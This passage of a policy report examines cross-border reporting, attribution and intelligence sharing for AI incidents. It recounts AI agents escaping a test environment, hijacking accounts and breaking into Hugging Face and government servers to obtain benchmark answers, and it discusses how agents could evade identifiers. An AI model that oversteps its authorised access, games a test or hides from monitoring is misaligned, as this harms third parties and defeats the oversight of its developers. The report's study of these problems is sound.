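None of these laws requires a company to tell a foreign government when the company's AI has harmed that government's country. California's emergency office may pass a report to the federal government, but the statute does not mention foreign governments. The closest requirement is in a separate article of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems such as those used in hiring. Companies must report serious incidents involving these systems to the authorities of the member state where the incident happened. This would cover an incident in France or Poland but not one in Australia, and the EU has postponed most of its rules on high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

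Data-breach laws do not fill the gap, since they usually require the organisation that held the data to report the breach. In Australia that would have been Services Australia, which did not know about the intrusion and apparently lost no personal information.

Governments have accepted a duty to warn other countries about nuclear accidents. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, they adopted a convention on early notification. If an accident releases radiation that could affect safety in another country, the state where it happened must notify the affected states at once, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The principle that whoever knows about a danger should warn those it threatens would carry over well to AI, although a harmful act by an AI is harder to define than radiation, and AI agents are much harder to count than reactors.

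Every country could instead pass a law like the one Australia is planning. A company would then have to follow dozens of different deadlines and definitions, and a small country might struggle to enforce its own law. A single body that received reports and passed them on, as WHO does, would be simpler. Chatham House, a London think tank, suggests that the UN's technology office could develop protocols for cross-border AI incidents without waiting for a treaty. The office would still depend on others to send it reports, and Chatham House points out that private companies control most of the relevant information.

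### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other directly about AI incidents. After Xi Jinping visited Donald Trump in Washington in September 2026, the White House published a fact sheet promising a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI). The fact sheet also announced a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, which is due to meet by November (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

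China's Foreign Ministry confirmed both the channel and the dialogue in a one-page statement that gave few details and kept the term "AI", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had pressed for the channel before the summit, said each government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. By 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

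Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen that month. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). The practical questions about the channel remain unanswered.

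Those questions matter because the channel is meant to prevent retaliation for an accident. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese ministry's computers during a test, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American servers and could reasonably suspect American intelligence. A prompt call from Washington might keep China from retaliating, but only if Beijing believed it. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

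The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. Armed forces kept close track of their warheads, so each government could expect to learn of such an incident quickly. The US government, by contrast, can warn China about a rogue agent only after an American company has reported it. The channel is also bilateral, so it would not have helped Australia.

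### The outbreak questions, rewritten for AI

The four questions that governments ask about an outbreak, on severity, novelty, spread and restrictions, could be rewritten for AI developers:

1. Did the AI cause serious harm, or gain access that could have led to it?
2. Did it do something that its developer had neither authorised nor expected?
3. Is there a significant risk that the incident will spread across borders?
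4. Is there a significant risk that another government will restrict the technology in response, or mistake the incident for an attack by a state?

As in the original, two yes answers would require notification. The developer would have to tell the affected governments within 24 hours of discovery. OpenAI would have had to answer these questions on 12 August.

Whether the Medicare breach was serious depends on how much weight is given to potential harm. Albanese called its direct implications minor, and based on the facts in OpenAI's email, most people would probably agree. The stolen credentials greatly strengthen the case that the breach was serious, but OpenAI did not report them until late September.

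The agent's behaviour was plainly unauthorised and, in June, unexpected. But if break-ins become routine, a developer could argue that they are no longer unexpected, and the duty to report would weaken as the problem grew.

Spread is the hardest idea to carry over from disease. An American company's agent had entered an Australian server, so in one sense the incident had already crossed a border, but almost anything an agent does on the open internet could meet that test. If spread means that the harm is likely to continue, it is less clear whether the incident had spread. The test run was over, and OpenAI had found no sign of continuing access. But its models had reached three other Australian agencies, and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, also linked OpenAI to swarms of agents that had probed the Institute of Health and Welfare and two American websites in May and June.

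The last question requires a company to predict a political reaction. An unexplained intrusion into a government health site could easily look like espionage, and Australia responded to this one by planning new restrictions. But a company that fears such restrictions has a reason to call them unlikely.

A cautious developer would have answered yes to the questions about unauthorised behaviour and spread, and notified Australia by 13 August, four weeks before OpenAI did. But a developer that wanted to avoid reporting could have answered yes only to the first question and not notified Australia at all.

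The outbreak rules limit this kind of discretion by listing diseases that countries must always report. A similar list for AI could include any case in which an agent enters a non-public part of a foreign government's computers. Developers could usually check this in their own logs, without predicting anyone's reaction. The rule should also require companies to report doubtful cases, such as the Victorian access key. This would produce some trivial reports, but a government can dismiss one in an afternoon.

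The list would also help because the company answers the questions itself, whereas public officials assess an outbreak. OpenAI already uses its own test. It told the Institute of Health and Welfare about its agents' activity only on 24 September, and said the activity had not met its disclosure thresholds, which it did not specify.

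## Establishing whether a person, a state or an AI caused the harm

If no developer comes forward, the victim of an intrusion has to attribute it, which means establishing who or what carried it out and who is legally responsible. When the intruder is an AI agent, investigators need to know which system acted, whether a human directed it, and which person, company or state must answer for the harm. They may be able to answer one of these questions but not the others.

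### Five days without a culprit

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an autonomous AI agent had carried out an entire intrusion into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company had more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack and used AI to reconstruct the sequence in hours.

Hugging Face did not know whose agent had broken in. It suggested that the attacker had either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without restrictions. Both suggestions assumed that somebody had chosen the model for the attack. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* also referred to "attackers" behind the agents.

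On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. They had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face to find the answers to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI explained in August that its security staff had followed up an alert on 19 July and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent". It was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

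People outside OpenAI still did not know exactly which systems had acted. OpenAI had named one released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and mentioned an unreleased one. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had implied there might be others. In late August OpenAI identified the unreleased model as mainly responsible. METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, more than the one or two suggested by earlier accounts, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Answering the simplest of the three questions had taken six weeks, with both the developer and the victim helping.

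### If OpenAI had stayed silent

Without OpenAI's statement, Hugging Face could have shown that an AI had attacked it, but not that the AI had done so without being told to. The best evidence that nobody had ordered the attack was in OpenAI's records, which contained the agents' instructions and written reasoning. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized".

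The choice of target would have been a useful clue. The agents were looking for the answers to a hacking test, which would be of little use to a criminal gang. Investigators might have guessed that the intruder was an AI that somebody was testing, but many companies and universities test AIs.

Police could also have asked internet companies whose accounts the intruder had used. The answers would have led them first to innocent people who were themselves victims. OpenAI found that its agents had got into four accounts on outside services and used one of them to relay traffic. The agents also launched attacks from an unsecured application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company.

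The police might still have reached OpenAI eventually. But the company could have stopped the agents on 19 July, repaired its own systems and told nobody, in which case Hugging Face would probably have kept looking for a human attacker.

### Safeguards that humans had lowered

Critics of the word "rogue" also argued that OpenAI's staff had deliberately weakened the safeguards. The company wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability, so it ran them without the filters that stop its public products from doing dangerous work. ABC News reported that some critics therefore found the outcome unsurprising. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, pointed out that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors take a story about dangerous models as a sign that the models are powerful.

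Later disclosures supported the critics. OpenAI had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop reported that OpenAI also found the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. This finding is strong evidence that the company's choices contributed to the attack.

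None of this shows that anybody directed the agents to attack Hugging Face, so "rogue" still fits them, but law enforcement has not treated that as an excuse for OpenAI. By late August, 15 state attorneys general had asked the company for more details, and Alabama's had issued a subpoena requiring it to hand over information.

Delangue's remark about intent matters for criminal law because hacking offences usually require that a person meant to gain access without permission. If no employee meant to, prosecutors may have nobody to charge, and the case becomes one about negligence or consumer protection.

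### The South Korean bank attacks

In autumn 2026 investigators in South Korea had good evidence that a human had directed an AI to attack financial firms, but they did not know who the human was. The attacks came to light on 30 September, and officials believed the hackers had used a Chinese tool called ARTEX (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). ARTEX is a free program that connects to a language model and searches networks for weaknesses. By mid-October the attacks had hit 16 financial firms and exposed about 100,000 personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*).

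After hacks on South Korean banks, the US security firm CrowdStrike examined records of the attacker's sessions with AI coding tools. Somebody had asked Anthropic's Claude where hackers usually sold stolen Korean data. CrowdStrike concluded with "moderate confidence" that the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money, according to AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026).

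The clues to the attacker's identity were much weaker. In one session, the user asked for help with a CV and gave an age of 26, but had earlier entered a birth date that would make them 19. Police linked 28 internet addresses to the attacks and found that most served to hide the attacker's real location. On 8 October, they were still considering whether the attacker was an individual or an organised group, according to Lee (2026) in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*.

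President Lee Jae Myung said AI had made it easy to hack without specialised skills. Investigators have long taken a sophisticated attack as a sign of a government agency or an experienced gang, because few others could manage one. They can no longer rely on that clue, because such an attack might now come from an amateur using an AI service or from an AI agent acting without human direction.

### When a state is responsible

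The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) sets out the rules on state responsibility. Courts and governments treat most of these rules as customary law, which binds states without their signature. The articles themselves are not a treaty.

Under the articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for its own organs, such as its army, ministries and intelligence agencies, even when an official exceeds their authority or disobeys instructions. The articles do not mention AI, but *Autonomous cyber capabilities and international law* treats autonomous systems as tools of the people who use them. On that view, if a military cyber unit's AI agent attacked a hospital instead of its assigned target, the government could not escape responsibility by saying that the agent had ignored its orders.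 A state may also be responsible for what it did before the system was used. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* discusses states' failures to make sure that the systems they develop or buy comply with international law.

In 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States, the International Court of Justice set a demanding test for when a state controls private people closely enough to be responsible for what they do. The United States had financed, trained and supplied the contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The Court held that the United States would be responsible for the contras' abuses only if it had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred. It found that the United States did not have such control, though it was responsible for its own support of the contras. By the same reasoning,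 a government that funds an AI company is not automatically responsible for an attack by the company's AI agents.

Finally, a state can become responsible afterwards by adopting somebody else's conduct as its own, though merely welcoming an attack is not enough. Militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979. Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, endorsed the occupation and refused to release the hostages, and the Court ruled that these decisions had made the occupation an act of the Iranian state.

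An AI that nobody operates falls outside most of these rules, as the table shows. The last row covers a state's own duty of due diligence.

| Ground of responsibility | What the injured state must show | Application to an AI with no operator |
|---|---|---|
| State organs | A government body did the harm, or its tool did | None, except perhaps if the AI escaped from a government body |
| Instruction, direction or control | The state gave the instructions or controlled the operation | None, because nobody is directing the AI |
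| Later adoption | The state acknowledged the act and made it its own | Only if a government embraces the attack, for example by protecting the AI and using what it stole |
| Due diligence | The state knew, or perhaps should have known, of the danger and did not take reasonable steps | Any host state, meaning a state where the AI's computers are |

### Why due diligence reaches furthest

An injured state can invoke due diligence without proving who launched an attack. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines. It still held Albania responsible in 1949, because Albania watched the channel so closely that it must have known about the mines, and it had not warned the ships.

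The Court also let Britain rely on indirect evidence, since Albania's control of its own waters made direct proof hard to obtain. A government attacked by an AI running in a foreign data centre would have similar trouble getting direct proof. It could, for example, show that the host state had received warnings, without having to prove who had released the AI.

The *Trail Smelter* arbitration concerned fumes from a private smelter in British Columbia that unintentionally damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington state. In 1941 the tribunal held that a state may not let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. It also limited the smelter's emissions and ordered the company to measure them. A company whose testing harms foreigners as a by-product resembles the smelter. However, Canada had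 agreed to the arbitration and had already accepted a duty to pay for earlier damage, so the case is a weaker precedent against a government that denies everything.

*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* argues that AI undermines due diligence as well, because due diligence, like sovereignty and attribution, depends on identifiable human intent. This is hard to reconcile with the two cases. Nobody identified the people who laid the mines, and the smelter's owners were trying to produce metal. The Corfu case depended on how Albanian officials behaved once they knew of the danger, and a court could judge officials in the same way if the danger came from an AI.

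A more serious difficulty is that officials may not know about an incident. The US government could hardly have stopped the Medicare breach in June, when OpenAI itself had not noticed it. A government that never requires companies to report incidents can often truthfully say it was unaware of them. Many lawyers argue that the duty also covers dangers a government should have known about. On that reading, ignorance is a much weaker excuse after the publicity around the 2026 incidents.

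Governments also disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 a group of UN experts listed it among voluntary norms, and Britain, Israel and New Zealand have since doubted that it is established law in cyberspace. Even where the duty applies, it requires only reasonable effort, so a poor country with few specialists is expected to do less than the United States. An AI could also move to another country's servers before the first host state had acted on a complaint.

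### Weighing uncertain evidence

A government often has to respond before investigators have finished. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating probabilities, shows how uncertain the government may still be about who was responsible. Suppose an intruder has broken into a finance ministry's computers. Based on past cases, officials estimate a 30 per cent chance that the intruder was a state, 65 per cent that it was criminals and 5 per cent that it was an AI acting without human direction. They then learn that the intruder worked for four days without a break, ignored the payment system, made no demands and copied files of no obvious value.

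The officials estimate how likely this evidence would be under each explanation. They multiply each estimate by that explanation's starting probability, then divide each product by the sum of all three, 0.165. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of this evidence | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state | 30% | 0.2 | 0.060 | 36% |
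| Criminals | 65% | 0.1 | 0.065 | 39% |
| An undirected AI | 5% | 0.8 | 0.040 | 24% |

The evidence makes an undirected AI almost five times as likely as before, but it is still the least likely explanation. Criminals are the most likely culprits, but the probability that they are responsible is below 50%. If officials raised their estimate of the probability of seeing this evidence after a state attack from just 0.2 to 0.25, the state would become the leading suspect.

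The same method shows how a developer's silence changes the probabilities. Suppose a developer whose AI caused the harm has a 50 per cent chance of coming forward within a week, and the chance of a false confession is 1 per cent under either of the other explanations. If a developer comes forward, the probability that an undirected AI was responsible rises to 94 per cent. If nobody does, it falls to 14 per cent and the probability of a state attack rises to 41 per cent. A company that keeps quiet to protect its reputation can therefore increase suspicion of a foreign government.

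The three explanations can overlap. A criminal may start an agent that goes far beyond the criminal's instructions, so investigators would need to ask who, if anyone, was directing the agent at each stage of an attack.

### False claims and mistaken retaliation

A state could order an attack and blame it on a "rogue AI". States have already posed as stateless groups. In April 2015 hackers calling themselves the Cyber Caliphate, a name that suggested a link to the Islamic State, knocked the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air. Investigators later linked the attack to Russian hackers, and in 2018 Britain attributed it to Russian military intelligence. Posing as a rogue AI would be easier than posing as a terrorist group, because the state could use a real AI and hide the instructions it had given.

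In the finance ministry example, suppose that state attacks look like the work of an undirected AI as often as attacks by an undirected AI do. The chance of seeing this evidence after a state attack is then also 0.8, and the probability that a state was responsible rises to 70 per cent. So if governments make a habit of falsely blaming their attacks on an undirected AI, other governments will have less reason to believe that explanation when it is true.

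The law limits what a state can gain by falsely blaming a rogue AI. If the AI belonged to one of its own agencies, the state is responsible anyway. If the state says the AI belonged to a private company or to nobody, but ran on its territory, due diligence would still require it to act. The injured government can ask it to shut the system down, preserve the records and let outsiders examine them. OpenAI let the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research investigate its models' behaviour in the Hugging Face case. A government that refused any such examination would deserve more suspicion, though an innocent one might also refuse to protect military secrets.

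The opposite mistake is to punish a state that did nothing. In February 1998, as the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into US military computers. Some of the traffic passed through the United Arab Emirates, and American officials suspected Iraq, but the culprits were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had coached them.

International law allows countermeasures, acts that would normally be illegal, only against a state that is responsible for a wrong. The International Law Commission warns that a government that acts on its own assessment does so at its own risk. If the assessment is mistaken, the retaliating state becomes the wrongdoer. With a 36 per cent probability of a state attack, retaliation would be unjustified almost two times in three, even assuming that any state attack came from the state the ministry suspected.

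Automated retaliation would be worse still. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* considers it highly problematic because automated systems currently seem unable to identify the legally required elements of a hostile operation. A defensive system could respond to an AI agent that had strayed from a test as if it were a military attack.

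It is safer for the ministry to disconnect the affected machines and ask the state where the traffic originates to stop it and save the evidence. Both steps are sensible whether the intruder turns out to be a spy, a thief or an AI.

### Identifiers, logs and customer checks

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes giving AI systems identifiers that others could use to look up their history. A website's operator could then see which company's agent was visiting and whom to contact if something went wrong. A cryptographic signature would make the identifier hard to forge.

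Identifiers would help most with agents that stay on their developer's own network. They would have done little to help Hugging Face, because the agents there used other people's credentials and accounts. An agent can evade the system if it can avoid displaying its identifier. The system works better if the data centre attaches the signature to all outgoing traffic, but this fails too once an agent relays its traffic through somebody else's computer. A missing identifier is also little reason for suspicion until most legitimate agents carry one.

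Logs are more useful for finding out whether a human directed an agent. In South Korea, session records gave investigators their best evidence of the attacker's motive, and OpenAI's records showed what its agents had been trying to do. A company could still edit its logs before handing them over. Investigators could detect this if the company had deposited a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's logs with an outside body, because edited logs would produce a different fingerprint. The fingerprint could not show that the logs were complete when it was made.

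Developers would have to keep these records long enough to investigate an incident, which conflicts with customers' privacy. OpenAI had to go back through months of old runs to find the Medicare breach, so deleting everything after 30 days would have destroyed the evidence. If somebody runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, no provider has logs.

Under customer checks, cloud and AI companies would have to verify who is paying for their services, as banks must. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed such a rule for foreign customers of American cloud companies. The checks would give police a name to start from and make it harder for an AI with no operator to rent a server. They would not have stopped the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI was running its own models. Criminals can also pass the checks with stolen documents, and an AI can break into the account of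 a customer who has already passed.

The bank attacker reportedly combined a Chinese hacking tool with models from DeepSeek and Zhipu AI in China and xAI in the United States, and ran some of the models through Anthropic's coding software. Even if all four companies had kept complete records, South Korean police would have needed help from both China and the United States to obtain them.

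## Sharing intelligence among governments and companies

Police who need records from another country can make a formal legal request, which often takes months. Intelligence services can pass information to a foreign partner within hours, but they attach conditions to it.

### Originator control

The most important condition is originator control, also known as the third-party rule. A service that receives a secret may not pass it on or use it for a new purpose without the consent of the service that supplied it, as the EU Fundamental Rights Agency explains in *Surveillance by intelligence services*. If Britain's MI5 tells its French counterpart about a suspect, the French service needs MI5's permission before it tells Algeria or gives the information to a prosecutor. The rule protects sources, since a report of a conversation between three people may reveal which of them talked.

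No court polices this rule in practice. Breaches are very hard to prove, according to *Trust and the Exchange of EU Classified Information* (Kartalova, 2024), and services obey mainly because they want to keep receiving information. An originator can refuse permission without giving reasons. Services often don't ask, because asking may make the originator worry about the relationship. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a case before the European Court of Human Rights, one government argued that without the rule, states might refuse to share at all.

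Originator control can also keep information from people who need it. Kartalova describes how national services can stop the parliamentarians who supervise Europol, the EU's police agency, from seeing classified material. In an AI incident, Britain might learn from American intelligence that an escaped agent was inside Kenyan hospital networks but have no right to tell Kenya.

Governments could agree in advance on an exception for urgent danger. Under a related 2015 directive, US intelligence agencies that learn somebody intends to kill, seriously injure or kidnap a person must generally warn the intended victim, even if the victim is a foreigner. But that wording might not cover an AI that disabled a hospital without anyone intending it.

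### Why larger groups share less

Intelligence services usually prefer to deal with one partner at a time. In *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners*, Byman (2025) describes how the United States gives South Korea intercepted communications and receives information from human sources in return. Every additional recipient increases the risk of a leak. If, for example, each recipient independently has a 2 per cent chance of leaking a given secret, the chance that at least one of *n* recipients leaks it is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

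| Who receives the secret | Recipients | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| One partner | 1 | 2% |
| The other members of a group of five | 4 | 8% |
| The other EU countries | 26 | 41% |
| The other members of Interpol | 195 | 98% |

The 2 per cent figure is invented, and real recipients are not equally careful. One careless recipient can add more risk than several careful ones combined. If nine recipients each have a 1 per cent chance of leaking, the combined risk is about 9 per cent, and adding a tenth with a 20 per cent chance raises it to about 27 per cent. Byman quotes the intelligence scholar Jennifer Sims as saying that the quality of an exchange generally depends on "the least trusted (most suspect) member of the group". Intelligence sharing is therefore a weakest-link problem, one whose result depends on the least capable or least willing participant.

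Members of a group as large as NATO tend to give it only general intelligence reports and save the details for partners they trust. NATO had an awkward example of why in 2008, when the new chairman of its intelligence committee was Sándor Laborc, a Hungarian intelligence chief who had spent six years at the KGB's academy in Moscow, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017).

The Five Eyes, an alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, is the main exception. Its members each cover different parts of the world, work in each other's facilities and have reportedly agreed not to spy on one another. They share intercepted communications automatically and in real time, according to Prospect, which drew on a 2023 report by a British parliamentary committee.

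This trust took more than 70 years to build and has survived serious security lapses in all five countries. It would be hard to reproduce quickly for AI. Even old partners can become more cautious. Odessa Journal's *Dutch intelligence is reducing its data sharing with U.S. intelligence agencies* reports that the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services told the newspaper *de Volkskrant* they had reduced sharing with the United States because of the political situation there.

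After the attacks of 11 September 2001, European intelligence services created the Counter Terrorism Group, an offshoot of an older club called the Club de Berne. The group brings together services from the EU countries, Norway and Switzerland but is not an EU body. Statewatch (2016) quotes a participant who stresses that membership of the club is voluntary. Hänni writes in *Prequel to the Present* that the domestic services have run a common database and a real-time information system in The Hague since July 2016.

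Countries that share a database are all exposed to what happens in any one of them. In February 2018, Austrian police raided the country's domestic intelligence service and seized large amounts of data. Foreign services feared that secrets they had supplied would leak, and several reportedly shared less with Austria afterward.

Interpol, which links the police forces of 196 countries, shares information that is much less sensitive with many more recipients. It issues red notices to ask police everywhere to find a wanted person and hold them for extradition, but each country decides whether to act. In March 2014 two passengers boarded Malaysia Airlines flight 370 using stolen passports that were already in Interpol's database, which Malaysia had not checked. The two men turned out to have no connection with the plane's disappearance, but the case showed that a widely shared database achieves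 little if member countries don't use it.

Interpol also issues purple notices, which describe criminals' methods and equipment. A purple notice about a rogue AI's methods could reach countries that no intelligence alliance would accept as members, but the government that requested the notice would have to assume that it would leak.

### Searching Europe's bank messages for terrorists

The Terrorist Finance Tracking Program gives investigators in one country the results of searches of another country's data, but not the data itself. Soon after 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began ordering SWIFT, a Belgian company whose network carries payment instructions between banks, to hand over messages stored in the United States. These messages typically show who is paying whom, how much, and through which banks. *The New York Times* revealed the programme in 2006.

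SWIFT kept identical copies of its messages in Europe and the United States until the end of 2009, when it changed its system so that many European messages would stay in Europe. The US Treasury then needed the EU's agreement to obtain them.

EU governments signed an interim deal on 30 November 2009, one day before a new treaty gave the European Parliament a veto over such agreements. Parliament rejected the deal in February 2010 by 378 votes to 196. Many members resented the timing and also objected to the content. SWIFT could not pick out individual suspects' messages, so it would have sent the Treasury data in bulk, mostly about people with no link to terrorism. Europeans would have had little chance to challenge misuse in American courts, and the EU had no equivalent access to American data.

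Parliament approved a revised agreement that July, after insisting that Europol be able to block transfers, according to Agence Europe's *Commission welcomes transatlantic cooperation in terrorist finance tracking*. The procedure now has four steps:

1. The Treasury requests certain types of message from certain regions, normally once a month, and explains the terrorist threat behind the request.
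2. Europol checks that the request is as narrow as possible. If Europol approves it, SWIFT must supply the data.
3. The Treasury keeps the data in a database with no connection to any other. Before searching it, an analyst must record why the target has a link to terrorism.
4. Overseers whom SWIFT and the European Commission have appointed review every search and can block it.

The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) covers the three years ending in November 2021. Europol received 33 requests, took about two days to handle each one and never had to ask for more information. The overseers reviewed all 29,807 searches, questioned 697 and blocked 114 for being too broad.

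The review team also examined 20 searches and found no breach of the rules. This is weak evidence, because even if one search in ten had broken the rules, a random sample of 20 would contain no breaches about 12 per cent of the time. The overseers' daily work is a much better safeguard. Europol's check is less convincing than it looks, because Europol receives almost half of the leads from all searches and so has a reason to approve requests.

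European investigators can ask the Treasury to run searches for them. They made 15 requests in the agreement's first six months and 508 in the three years under review, so the monthly average rose from 2.5 to 14. The Treasury's answers to the 508 requests contained 47,845 leads, and it volunteered another 10,884. In 202 cases it found nothing, though investigators may infer from this that a suspect is avoiding banks. Leads from earlier years helped police investigate attacks in Stockholm, Barcelona and Turku.

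Nobody has published how many of these leads were useful, though the European Commission called the programme a key and efficient instrument. The Treasury complained that it often received no feedback from European governments. Wahl reported that the previous review, in 2019, had recommended regular feedback. The leads also arrived on paper because the programme's security arrangements did not allow the Treasury to send them digitally.

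A similar procedure could work for AI companies' logs. A foreign government could give a developer the addresses of its important computers, and the developer could search its agents' activity for those addresses every day. Independent overseers could check the searches. The government would receive only the matches, so it would not see customers' conversations or the developer's research. Daily searches might have revealed the Medicare breach in June rather than August.

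A similar programme for rogue AI would be harder to run than the SWIFT programme, since many companies hold the relevant logs and keep them in different formats. Governments would also need a new agreement to trace a rogue AI's money, because they are allowed to use the SWIFT data only against terrorism and its financing.

### What companies share with one another

Cybersecurity companies and their customers have shared warnings for decades. After Robert Morris's program spread across the internet in 1988, the Pentagon funded the first computer emergency response team, at Carnegie Mellon University. Most countries now have a national team that collects reports of attacks, warns potential victims and exchanges information with teams abroad. Many industries also have threat-sharing centres, known as ISACs. American banks set up one of the earliest in 1999.

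These organisations use a simple form of originator control called the Traffic Light Protocol. The sender marks a warning red if only the named recipients may see it, amber or green if they may pass it on within limits, and clear if anyone may have it. The system works fairly well because the most useful information is often trivial, such as an internet address that an attacker used. A bank can share that address without revealing much about itself. Companies still worried about lawsuits, so in 2015 Congress gave legal protection to those that shared such information.

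AI developers have a newer and smaller arrangement. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the participants. They may share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to the models and dangerous capabilities, including "model autonomy". Recipients may use the information only for safety and security.

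The participants have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum calls the first year's results promising but has published no figures that would let outsiders judge them.

The arrangement fits rogue AI poorly. It defines a threat as an attempt to gain access to a frontier model or manipulate it, so a model that attacks somebody else does not count, although a member could report the incident under model autonomy. Neither Hugging Face, the victim of the best-known incident, nor the Chinese developers participate. The Forum plans to include other AI companies and is exploring what it could share with governments.

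The Frontier Model Forum also warns that companies will share less if sharing triggers a legal duty to report. The Forum has an interest in light regulation, but the problem is real. If a developer knew that every near miss it described to a competitor would also go to a regulator, its lawyers would probably advise it to say nothing. A law could avoid this by basing the duty on the incident itself, whether or not the company had told its competitors.

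Sharing between companies and the US government is less organised. On 12 June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models over a jailbreak that the company considered narrow. Anthropic restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with officials. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, blames the confusion partly on the lack of a shared set of facts and calls for a centre where government and companies would pool information about AI threats. Much of what officials know about foreign attempts to misuse AI is classified, so such a centre would need company staff with security clearances, which would make it difficult to include foreign companies.

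### The network of AI institutes

Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya, founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. China is not a member. In their *Mission statement* (2024), the founders spoke of helping governments understand AI's risks and suggesting ways to reduce them. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

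The network now concentrates on how to test AI systems. In July 2026 it met in Seoul and completed its first guide for outside testers, which covers topics such as choosing benchmarks and making results comparable, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). At the meeting, Canada's institute argued for openness about methods but "selective disclosure" of dangerous details, such as successful jailbreaks.

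The network is still not an emergency service. Australia and the United States were both members when OpenAI's warning about Medicare sat unread in a public inbox. The institutes employ people who could understand a technical report about a rogue agent, and common testing methods would help them compare findings. But to handle emergencies they would also need staff on call, secure communications and permission to share secrets, which their remit to improve measurement does not provide.

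### What to share about a rogue AI

Governments and companies chasing a rogue AI would need several kinds of information, and some are much cheaper to disclose than others.

| Information | How a recipient could use it | What disclosure could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Internet addresses and hijacked accounts | Block the AI and warn the accounts' owners | Little, though it may identify victims |
| Behavioural signatures, such as the order in which the AI probes a network | Recognise the AI after it changes address | Shows the AI what to change, and may reveal how defenders detect it |
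| Payment trails | Find the companies renting computers to it | Exposes the finances of innocent customers |
| Cryptographic fingerprint of the model file | Find exact copies in data centres | Almost nothing |
| Logs of instructions and reasoning | Learn what the AI was trying to do and whether a person directed it | Exposes trade secrets and customers' data, and may help people sue the developer |
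| The model itself | Study its behaviour and build ways to detect it | Gives away the developer's most valuable asset, and lets recipients run it without safeguards |

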